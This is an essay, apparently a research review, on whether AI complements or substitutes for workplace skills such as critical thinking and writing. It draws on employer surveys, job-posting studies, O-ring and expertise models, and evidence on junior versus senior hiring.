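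Reliance on self-report is a serious limitation. To say that a task took less effort, a worker has to imagine doing the same task without AI, and people may misjudge how carefully they think. Because people find it hard to observe their own thinking, Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by asking about actions, such as checking a fact against another source. They also showed participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which made the questions clearer but may have led some people to count ordinary proofreading as critical thinking.

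Putting less effort into checking an AI tool's answers can also be efficient if the tool is reliable, or a mistake if it isn't. The survey recorded confidence but not whether the AI's answers were correct, so it can't distinguish these cases. It also can't show whether workers are losing the ability to think critically, because each worker was surveyed only once.

Experiments can test for a loss of skill more directly. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of programming that depends most on finding flaws. Some people who used AI to explain the code still did well. This is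 good evidence that AI can hinder learning, but the experiment tested people on something new, soon after a short task, so it doesn't show that experienced workers lose skills they already have.

A study of Polish doctors is more relevant to experienced workers. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different ability from weighing an argument. The evidence that AI weakens established critical thinking is therefore still thin.

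If AI does weaken critical thinking, the skill becomes harder to classify. Lee and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, without the regular practice that would prepare them. If employers wanted as much critical thinking as before but fewer people could offer it, pay for the skill would rise. A researcher who looked only at pay would then call it complementary, although AI had only reduced its supply.

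### What employers say they want

Employers rate critical thinking highly when asked directly. *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Ash, 2026) presents a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works to expand higher education. In August 2026 they asked 2,500 Americans who make hiring decisions how important eight skills are in entry-level workers. According to NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026), 83% called communication "very important", compared with 69% for civil discourse, 68% for critical thinking and 65% for adaptability. The ability to use AI tools came last, at 30%.

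These ratings are evidence that employers value critical thinking, but they don't establish that it complements AI. A single survey can't show whether demand has risen, since employers might have given critical thinking the same rating before ChatGPT existed. Respondents can also call a skill very important without giving anything up, as they would have to if they paid extra for it.

The survey asked one question about change, and about two-thirds of employers said that AI had affected the skills they look for in entry-level workers. Lin (2026) reports in *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey* that those who named AI-related skills mentioned writing effective prompts and verifying the accuracy of results. Others said that human skills such as collaboration had become more important. Verification overlaps heavily with critical thinking, so these answers are some evidence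 that AI has raised demand for at least that part of it.

According to NPR, 83% of organisations with 500 to 999 employees reported a change, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten. This may be because larger organisations use AI more, or simply because they review their hiring criteria more often.

Nearly half of the employers said that critical thinking was difficult or very difficult to find in entry-level applicants, more than for any other skill, while 38% said the same of using AI tools well. Yet the Oxford researchers detected no pay premium for analytical thinking, even though scarcity should raise pay. This may be because employers can't easily tell from an application who thinks critically, so they can't offer those applicants more. They might instead pay more to graduates of selective universities, hoping that they think critically.

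Other surveys agree more about critical thinking's ranking than about its shortage. In Strada's *Entry Level Hiring in the AI Era*, employers rated eight skills from 1 to 5 on their importance and on how well new employees performed them. Critical thinking and communication ranked highest in importance, at 4.3 each, and AI literacy ranked lowest, at 3.6. Employers rated new employees' critical thinking at 4.0, 0.3 below its importance. The gap was larger for self-management, at 0.4.

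The ranking also depends on which options a survey lists. *Early Career Skills Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey by the business school Drexel LeBow, included personal conduct. Employers valued reliability, professionalism and ethical judgement most, ahead of cognitive and interpersonal skills.

Surveys that ask about change give more mixed results. For *What employers really want* (2026), GMAC, which runs the GMAT business school entrance exam, surveyed 621 recruiters in 39 countries. Skill in using AI tools grew in importance faster than any other skill, and employers expected it to be their top priority in five years. Data analysis rose from tenth to fourth place in a year. So the skill that ranks last in the Gallup survey is gaining importance fastest among recruiters of business graduates. The results are compatible because Gallup's ranking measures a level while GMAC's finding measures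 a change, and the surveys cover different jobs.

According to CHRO Association's *New data shows a more hopeful outlook for entry level hires*, 42% of the senior executives in another survey said that entry-level roles now involve more analytical work, and 41% said that routine administrative tasks were fading. This is the most direct support in these surveys for calling critical thinking complementary. But a job can become more analytical just because the other work has gone. If a trainee used to spend ten hours a week on analysis and thirty on filing, and the firm now hires the trainee only for the ten hours of analysis, the role is entirely analytical but demand for analysis hasn't increased.

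### The skill in parts

Researchers would clear up much of the confusion by asking about narrower abilities. Lin quotes Steve Pemberton of Seramount, a company that advises human resources departments, on a customer update that AI drafts in seconds. A person still has to spot that the draft commits the firm to a delivery date nobody has confirmed, choose whom to tell, and set out the next steps. Before that, somebody had to decide that the customer needed an update. The example involves several abilities that people call critical thinking, and AI may affect each differently.

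#### Finding flaws in an argument

This is the ability closest to O\*NET's definition, and it has the best case for being substitutable. If a report claims that an advertising campaign raised sales, but its own table shows that sales began to rise a month before the campaign, the page contains everything needed to find the flaw. A language model can read that page faster than any person. Handa and colleagues' results suggest that people already use Claude for this kind of work.

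Critical thinking is arguably a complement to AI because many flaws can't be found by reading a draft alone. Pemberton's delivery date looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the warehouse hasn't confirmed it. A person who knows such facts becomes more valuable as AI produces more drafts that need checking against them. But this advantage may not last, because a firm can connect the AI to its warehouse records. People would then have an advantage only with facts that nobody has written down.

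#### Framing the problem

The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey counted setting clear goals and refining prompts as critical thinking. Choosing the right question matters more when answers are quicker to produce. If an analysis that once took a week takes an hour, a manager can get forty done in a week, and the gain depends on whether they address anything the firm needs to know. On this reasoning, framing the question complements automation, and employers who ask for prompt-writing skills seem to agree.

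Prompt-writing may be a temporary form of the skill, though. People need careful prompts when a model misunderstands vague ones. Claude already tends to ask clarifying questions, and a model that asks good ones takes over part of the framing. Choosing the goal seems harder for a model to take over, since a shop owner who wants to work fewer hours needs different advice from the same accounts than one who wants to open a second branch. But the owner's preferences aren't a skill, and an employee who only passes them on adds little.

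#### Checking output

The argument that critical thinking is complementary is mostly about checking. Suppose an office produces 60 documents a week. Each takes an hour to write and ten minutes to check, so the office needs 60 hours of writing and 10 hours of checking. A program then writes all the documents, but each takes twenty minutes to check because nobody in the office wrote it. The office now needs 20 hours of checking and no writing. Demand for checking has doubled with no increase in output, so checking is a p-complement of the program, even though total hours have fallen from 70 to 20.

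A second program could reverse this result by reviewing every document and sending only one in five to a person. The office would then need 4 hours of human checking, fewer than before it had any AI. Whether checking is complementary therefore depends on whether machines improve faster at producing work or at reviewing it.

It also depends on how often the machine makes mistakes and how much they cost. A check is worth paying for if

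p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a document contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer finds it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $10 in wages and finds 80% of errors. If an error costs $200, checking pays only when more than 6.25% of documents contain one. If an error costs $20,000, it pays when more than about one document in 1,600 does. As the machine becomes more accurate, the office will stop checking its cheap documents long before its expensive ones. The workers who told Lee and colleagues that they simply relied on AI for low-stakes tasks may have been applying a rough version of this rule.

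Better machines can therefore raise demand for checking at first, as firms use them for more work, and lower it later, as errors become rarer. A study that covers only the early years would correctly find that checking complemented the machines during that period.

#### Taking responsibility for a decision

Somebody has to answer to the customer if a delivery is late. An employer can dismiss or promote a person for a decision, and a court can hold that person liable, but neither can do the same to a program. If AI leads firms to make more decisions, and a person must take responsibility for each one, demand for people who do this well should rise. This is consistent with Drexel LeBow's finding that employers value reliability and ethical judgement most.

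Whether taking responsibility for a decision counts as critical thinking depends on the definition. NACE includes making decisions, while O\*NET rates decision-making separately and has no skill for accepting the consequences. Responsibility is also partly a legal arrangement. Firms already answer for much of what their employees do, and a firm could accept liability for an AI system's decisions and insure against mistakes. It would then not need a person to sign off on each one. The skill would keep its value only if the person signing off made better decisions than the machine would alone, which depends on how well that person can find flaws and check output.

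Researchers who rely on the Lightcast label can't tell which of these abilities an employer is asking for. If employers start writing "verifies AI output" instead of "critical thinking", requests for critical thinking could fall while demand for checking rises.

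## Does a skill stay in the same group in every occupation?

Splitting critical thinking into narrower abilities removes one source of disagreement, but even a narrow skill may gain value in one occupation and lose it in another. Proofreading, for example, may become more valuable for professors and less valuable for editorial assistants. Some researchers still expect a skill's value to change in much the same way wherever people use it, and they have good reasons.

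### The case for one label per skill

Autor and Thompson argue against what they call the "law of one price for skill", which predicts that a skill earns the same pay everywhere because workers can take it from one employer to another. If banks paid more for bookkeeping than hospitals did, bookkeepers would leave hospitals for banks until the difference disappeared. Under this law, software that keeps books cheaply lowers the pay for bookkeeping everywhere, so the skill stays in the same group in every occupation. The law is probably a fair account of skills that people can use in almost any office, such as fast typing.

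Labels that ignore occupation have also predicted changes in demand. Postings in the freelance clusters that Teutloff and colleagues called substitutable fell by 24% relative to unaffected clusters, and the Burning Glass Institute's labels predicted changes in demand better than chance. If the labels had been right in half of all jobs and wrong in the rest, the gains and losses would have largely cancelled out. The freelance result is weaker support than it looks, though, because a cluster such as blog writing describes a job as much as a skill. It covers people who sell blog posts but not those who write as part of another job.

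There is also a practical argument for giving each skill one label. A college that designs a course doesn't know which jobs its students will take, so it needs a list of skills worth teaching to all of them. Labelling each of O\*NET's 35 skills separately in each of 910 occupations would produce 31,850 labels, many of them based on very little data. If 20 advertisements for beekeepers mention writing in a normal year, chance alone will often move that number by four or five, so a researcher couldn't tell a real fall of 20% from noise. Pooling the occupations gives a much more reliable estimate, but only of the average across them.

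Some skills seem to keep their value across a group of related occupations. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, collected AI-related job advertisements from ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. Advertisements for the jobs that used AI most listed the same few skills, including Python, SQL (a language for querying databases) and machine learning. But between three quarters and four fifths of the advertisements were for scientific and technical occupations, and the shared skills hardly spread beyond them. The search terms explain part of this concentration, since they included "data science" and would have missed an advertisement for a marketing assistant who drafts emails with a chatbot.

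### Writing in two jobs

The opposing view is that employers pay for a whole job, so the value of a skill depends on what else the job contains. For example, a copywriter and a surveyor who assesses houses for heat pumps both need to write well, but the copywriter sells the text itself, while the surveyor writes a report on each house as part of the inspection work.

Suppose an AI program doubles the amount of text a copywriter can produce, and clients respond to lower prices by ordering 60% more. Agencies that employed 100 copywriters then need 80. Suppose also that a surveyor spends two hours on each visit and two on each report, completing ten surveys in a 40-hour week. If the program cuts the time for a report to half an hour, the surveyor can complete 16. If the price falls in line with the time saved and customers order 92% more surveys, firms that employed 100 surveyors need 120.

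Assume that employers advertise each job once a year and always ask for writing.

| Postings that ask for writing | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Surveyors | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Both | 200 | 200 | 0% |

A researcher who pooled the two occupations would conclude that AI had no effect on the demand for writing, which is wrong for both. The pooled result also depends on the mix of jobs. In a country with 300 copywriters and 100 surveyors, the same changes would reduce the total from 400 to 360, a fall of 10%. With 100 copywriters and 300 surveyors, the total would rise by 10%. Writing would look substitutable in the first country and complementary in the second, even though AI affected each occupation identically in both. Such differences may be one reason why the Oxford researchers found different results in different countries.

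The number of surveyor postings that ask for writing has risen by 20%, but the total hours surveyors spend writing have fallen by about half. Before the program, 100 surveyors each spent 20 hours a week on reports, or 2,000 hours in total. Now 120 surveyors each spend eight hours, or 960 in total, and customers pay mostly for the inspection. The program has made surveyors more valuable but probably hasn't made their writing more valuable, and a count of postings can't separate the two. Evidence that a skill is complementary in a growing occupation may therefore only show that the occupation is growing.

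The main weakness of the law of one price is that employers hire people who have all the skills a job requires. Writing is portable, but a copywriter can't easily share in the surveyors' gains, because that would mean learning to inspect houses.

### When one weak task spoils the product

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model explains why the other tasks matter. It is named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product requires several steps, and a failure at any one of them ruins it. If a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 35% of the time.

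If a machine takes over nine of the steps and gets each right 99% of the time, a worker who improves from 90% to 99% on the remaining step raises the success rate by 8.2 percentage points. Without the machine, the same improvement would have added only 3.5 points. Automation has therefore more than doubled the value of the worker's accuracy on that step, even though the worker's skill hasn't changed. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's general version of this argument, that making one link of a production chain more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

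Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the output is the four qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task give an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over one task but does it only half as well, with a quality of 1. The worker can now spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to about 19. The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls this the "focus effect" and sets out the steps of the model. Output rises whenever

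θ > q × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

where n is the number of tasks, k is the number that machines take over, θ is the quality of the machine's work, and q is the quality the worker achieved on each task before. With one task out of four automated, θ only has to exceed 42% of q.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of the job, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. A score that adds up exposed tasks doesn't account for this dependence.

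According to the newsletter, firms have more reason to automate jobs that consist of a few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, than jobs with many, such as management consulting, even though consultants score higher on exposure to AI. If a firm spends $10 million to automate the only task left for people, it saves the entire wage, but if 19 other tasks remain, it still has to employ somebody to do them. Driving is nearly the whole job for a long-haul trucker, so a self-driving vehicle threatens that job. A plumber also drives throughout the day, but a self-driving van would give the plumber time to prepare for the next repair.

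The O-ring model applies only where every task is essential. A travel agent who stops handing out printed city guides can still sell holidays, and a machine that prints the guides does little to raise the value of the agent's other skills. How tasks interact may also depend on the employer. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm that divides tasks between machines and workers without fully knowing which tasks the workers prefer. The tasks are substitutes if the firm knows those preferences well, but can become complements if it knows little about them. The same tasks could therefore be substitutes at one firm and complements at another with the same machines.

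Few researchers have estimated how much a worker's other skills matter. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how skilled workers are at different tasks, then use a model to project how automation by generative AI would affect each person's wage. In these projections, moderate exposure benefits workers on average and high exposure harms them, but the effects differ widely even within one occupation, because workers may be good at different parts of the same job.

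### Whether the expert or the simple tasks disappear

In the O-ring model, automating one of a worker's tasks tends to make the remaining ones more valuable. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* is less optimistic because it also considers who else could do the remaining tasks. Its two main assumptions are that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse, and that each worker in an occupation must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

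Pay tends to fall when a machine takes over the hardest task, as happened to the inventory clerks, and to rise when it takes over the easy ones, as happened to the accounting clerks. Taxi drivers resemble the inventory clerks. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that deep knowledge of local streets once set them apart. Satellite navigation now gives any driver that knowledge. The O-ring model would predict that taxi drivers gain because they can concentrate on driving, but millions of people can drive, so their pay would plausibly fall.

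To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise in each task by the words in its official description, so that the scores didn't depend on their own opinion of the task. Words that are rare in ordinary English and specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing, count as signs of expertise. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained, using software to match tasks that had only been reworded.

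Occupations that required one standard deviation more expertise paid between 16% and 31% more, even after controlling for education and type of occupation. Autor and Thompson found that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. They also found that the number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that gained tasks employing more people and those that lost tasks employing fewer, much as one would expect if the amount of work had changed.

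These results may explain why wages often rose in occupations with many routine tasks even though employment in them fell. In professional and technical jobs, the routine tasks were chores such as filing and data entry, so removing them left more expert work. In basic clerical and assembly jobs, the routine tasks were often the hardest part, so removing them left work that almost anybody could do. Record-keeping software therefore had opposite effects on pay in the two kinds of occupation.

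This is the best evidence that the effect of automation depends on the occupation, but it has limits. A task description may contain rare words because a field has its own jargon, not because the work is difficult. Expertise also can't be ranked on a single scale, since a surgeon can't do an electrician's job. And the data end in 2018, before language models could do much. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, apply a similar idea to generative AI. They describe two opposing effects on wages. AI pushes wages up by making workers more productive, but it pushes them down by reducing the expertise needed to enter an occupation, so more people compete for the work.

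### Junior and senior staff

If a skill's value depends on the rest of the job, that value should also differ between a trainee and a manager in the same occupation. Autor and Thompson suggest that basic coding is a minor matter for a senior software engineer but specialised expertise for a junior one.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés from about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms to test whether AI affects junior and senior workers differently. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others within six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept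 growing at its earlier pace. Adopters mostly hired fewer junior workers and did not dismiss more people.

To see whether the work itself also changed, they used a language model to list the O\*NET tasks required in 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms, then compared the tasks that the same firm listed for the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. At adopting firms, tasks that AI could do became rarer in advertisements for junior staff, with a gap of 15 to 17 percentage points between the least and most exposed tasks, but not in advertisements for senior staff. The difference between junior and senior staff is barely significant in one version of the test (p = 0.049) and narrowly misses significance in a stricter one (p = 0.072), so the evidence is only suggestive. If the difference is real, demand for a skill such as drafting or debugging fell for junior staff but held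 steady for senior staff in the same occupation.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether AI would let juniors take over some of their seniors' work, but found no sign of it in the job advertisements.

Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* (2026) summarises a study by Wei Cai, Philip Berger and two co-authors that found a similar division among firms in the S&P 1500, an index of large and smaller listed American companies. The study used job postings from more than 60,000 employer websites. Weekly postings fell by as much as 18.9% at the firms most exposed to generative AI. Employers cut back on administrative staff, junior analysts and other entry-level office workers, while demand for senior technical and managerial staff rose. The researchers conclude that generative AI complements high-level white-collar jobs and substitutes for low-level ones. Firms that spend heavily on research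 and development were an exception, because they reduced hiring at every level, including senior roles.

The pattern can also differ between occupations. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. Most of the rise in experience requirements for software jobs came from employers asking for more experience under the same job title. The freelance study similarly found that novices lost ground in complementary clusters.

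Remote work may explain part of these results. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. Occupations exposed to generative AI are mostly ones that people can do from home, and the rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach new staff remotely, so firms may prefer experienced people whether or not the firms use AI.

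A difference of two standard deviations in exposure on either measure, taken alone, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Their criticism applies most directly to studies that infer AI use from occupations, and they exempt research that uses other measures. Hosseini and Lichtinger identify firms that adopt AI from the firms' own advertisements, so their main result is less vulnerable. But adopters are concentrated in information and professional services, where remote work is common. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for anything that affects a whole firm in a given quarter, and for trends among juniors in each broad industry. Neither control would remove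 the effect of a firm's own move to remote work if it mainly harmed juniors.

Another reason for caution is that junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those expectations are wrong, junior employment could recover, along with demand for skills that now look substitutable.

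### Changes within occupations

Job postings and résumés show which people firms hire, while O\*NET's ratings show what each occupation requires. Cantarella and colleagues compared the ratings from 2011 with those from 2025 and found that required proficiency rose in capabilities exposed to AI, but the overall range of capabilities narrowed. They examined 78,117 pairs of an occupation and a capability, such as economists and active learning. Within an occupation, required proficiency rose about 0.5 percentage points more for a capability that scored 0.25 higher on their 0-to-1 scale of exposure to AI. Across 372 occupations, the same difference in exposure was associated with a fall of about 3.5 points in the total of all the capabilities an occupation required.

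The scores for an occupation's most exposed capabilities can rise while its total score falls. For example, if an occupation needs ten capabilities at a score of 50 each, the total is 500. If the three most exposed rise to 52 and the other seven fall to 47, the total drops to 485.

The result for single capabilities gives some support for giving a skill the same label in every occupation, because exposure has the same average effect within many different occupations. It doesn't show which label a skill should get. Cantarella and colleagues state that their index isn't designed to measure complementarity or substitution, and an occupation may require better writing from its workers while employing fewer of them. The average also has exceptions. On a second measure of exposure, based on research and news coverage of AI, the association was negative or close to zero for critical thinking and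 for judgement and decision-making, though the measure based on tests of AI models didn't fully confirm this.

The evidence for the narrowing is strongest for abilities. When the researchers analyzed O\*NET's abilities, skills and areas of knowledge separately, the estimates for skills and for knowledge were still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The result for single capabilities was also weaker when they did not weight level by importance.

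Timing is a larger problem, because the ratings cover 14 years but the test results for AI models begin only in 2023. Some occupations had no new ratings in 2025, so the researchers used the latest earlier ones. Much of the change they measured therefore probably happened before language models were in wide use. Reading and reasoning, which language models do well, may have become more important in office jobs during the 2010s for unrelated reasons.

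### Labels that go out of date

A label can also become outdated within a few years. The 2023 exposure scores and the labels in the freelance study both reflect what language models could do when ChatGPT was new.

Truck driving is an older example. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane classed it as non-routine manual work and expected computers to have little effect on it. The newsletter by aleximas reports that two companies, Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics, now run large pilots and commercial services with self-driving trucks on a limited set of routes. The 2003 label fairly described what computers could do at the time, but drivers could not have used it to foresee this change.

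The O-ring model suggests that a skill may change groups abruptly. Suppose that, in the earlier job with four tasks and eight hours, the machine costs nothing to use and is equally good at all four tasks. The firm chooses the division of work that gives the most output. The worker's contribution is that output minus what the machine would produce alone.

| Quality of the machine on each task | Best output with the worker | Output of the machine alone | Worker's contribution |
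|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

When the machine's quality is 4 or more, the worker spends the whole day on a single task and does it at a quality of 8. Each improvement in the machine up to 6 increases the worker's contribution, so a researcher who watched the machine improve from 2 to 6 would call the worker's skill complementary. As the machine improves from 6 to 8, that contribution disappears. The example assumes that the firm can sell any amount at the same price, which makes the size of the gains unrealistic, but the rise and sudden fall don't depend on the exact numbers. A label based on the early years would not warn workers about the fall.

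Pay can also change direction when machines take over different parts of a job in turn. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, which lowered the expertise required and opened the jobs to more people. Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over the simple physical tasks. The remaining jobs could be scarcer, more technical and better paid, and could require more expertise.

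Economic models rarely allow for such changes. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, uses one constant for how well AI and human labour complement each other. Its developers acknowledge that the real relationship is likely to be much more complex and to change over time.

### A test that could settle the dispute

If a skill is complementary or substitutable regardless of the job, demand for it should change by a similar amount in every occupation that uses it, whereas the changes should differ widely between occupations if its group depends on the job. A researcher could test this by measuring how much of the variation in these changes lies between skills and how much lies between occupations for the same skill.

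The table gives invented changes in the number of postings that ask for two skills.

| Skill | Copywriters | Surveyors | Nurses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −20% | +20% | 0% | 0% |
| Record-keeping | −22% | −18% | −20% | −20% |

Record-keeping falls by about a fifth everywhere, so a single label describes it well. The average for writing is accurate only for nurses.

The overall average is −10%. The total variation is the average of the squared distances between each figure and that average, and it can be divided into three parts. In this example, 43% comes from the difference between the two skills, and 34% comes from differences between occupations that affect both skills, such as the growth in surveying. The remaining 23% comes from particular combinations of skill and occupation, because writing does unusually badly among copywriters and unusually well among surveyors.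 If the first part made up most of the variation in real data, lists of skills would be justified. If the second did, labelling occupations would make more sense. Only a large third part would show that a skill needs a separate label in each job.

The calculation would be harder with real postings because small numbers produce differences by chance, as they did for the beekeepers. The researcher could randomly split each occupation's postings in half and calculate the changes in each half. A difference between occupations is probably real if it appears in both halves and probably noise if it appears in only one.

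The answer may also depend on how broad the labels are. "Critical thinking" covers several abilities, so its value could vary between occupations because employers mean different things by it. If narrower labels reduced the variation, part of the dispute would be about what the labels mean. Separating junior from senior postings would show whether occupation or seniority matters more. Repeating the calculation with pay would help distinguish a skill that has gained value from one that merely belongs to a growing occupation, as writing did among the surveyors.

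Because labels may become outdated, the final step would be to test how well they predict later data. The researcher would use postings from 2023 and 2024 to make two sets of labels, one with a single label for each skill and one with a label for each skill in each occupation, and then check both against postings from 2025 and 2026. The detailed set would always fit the earlier years better because it has many more labels to adjust. Using 31,850 labels instead of 35 would be justified only if the detailed set also predicted the later years better.
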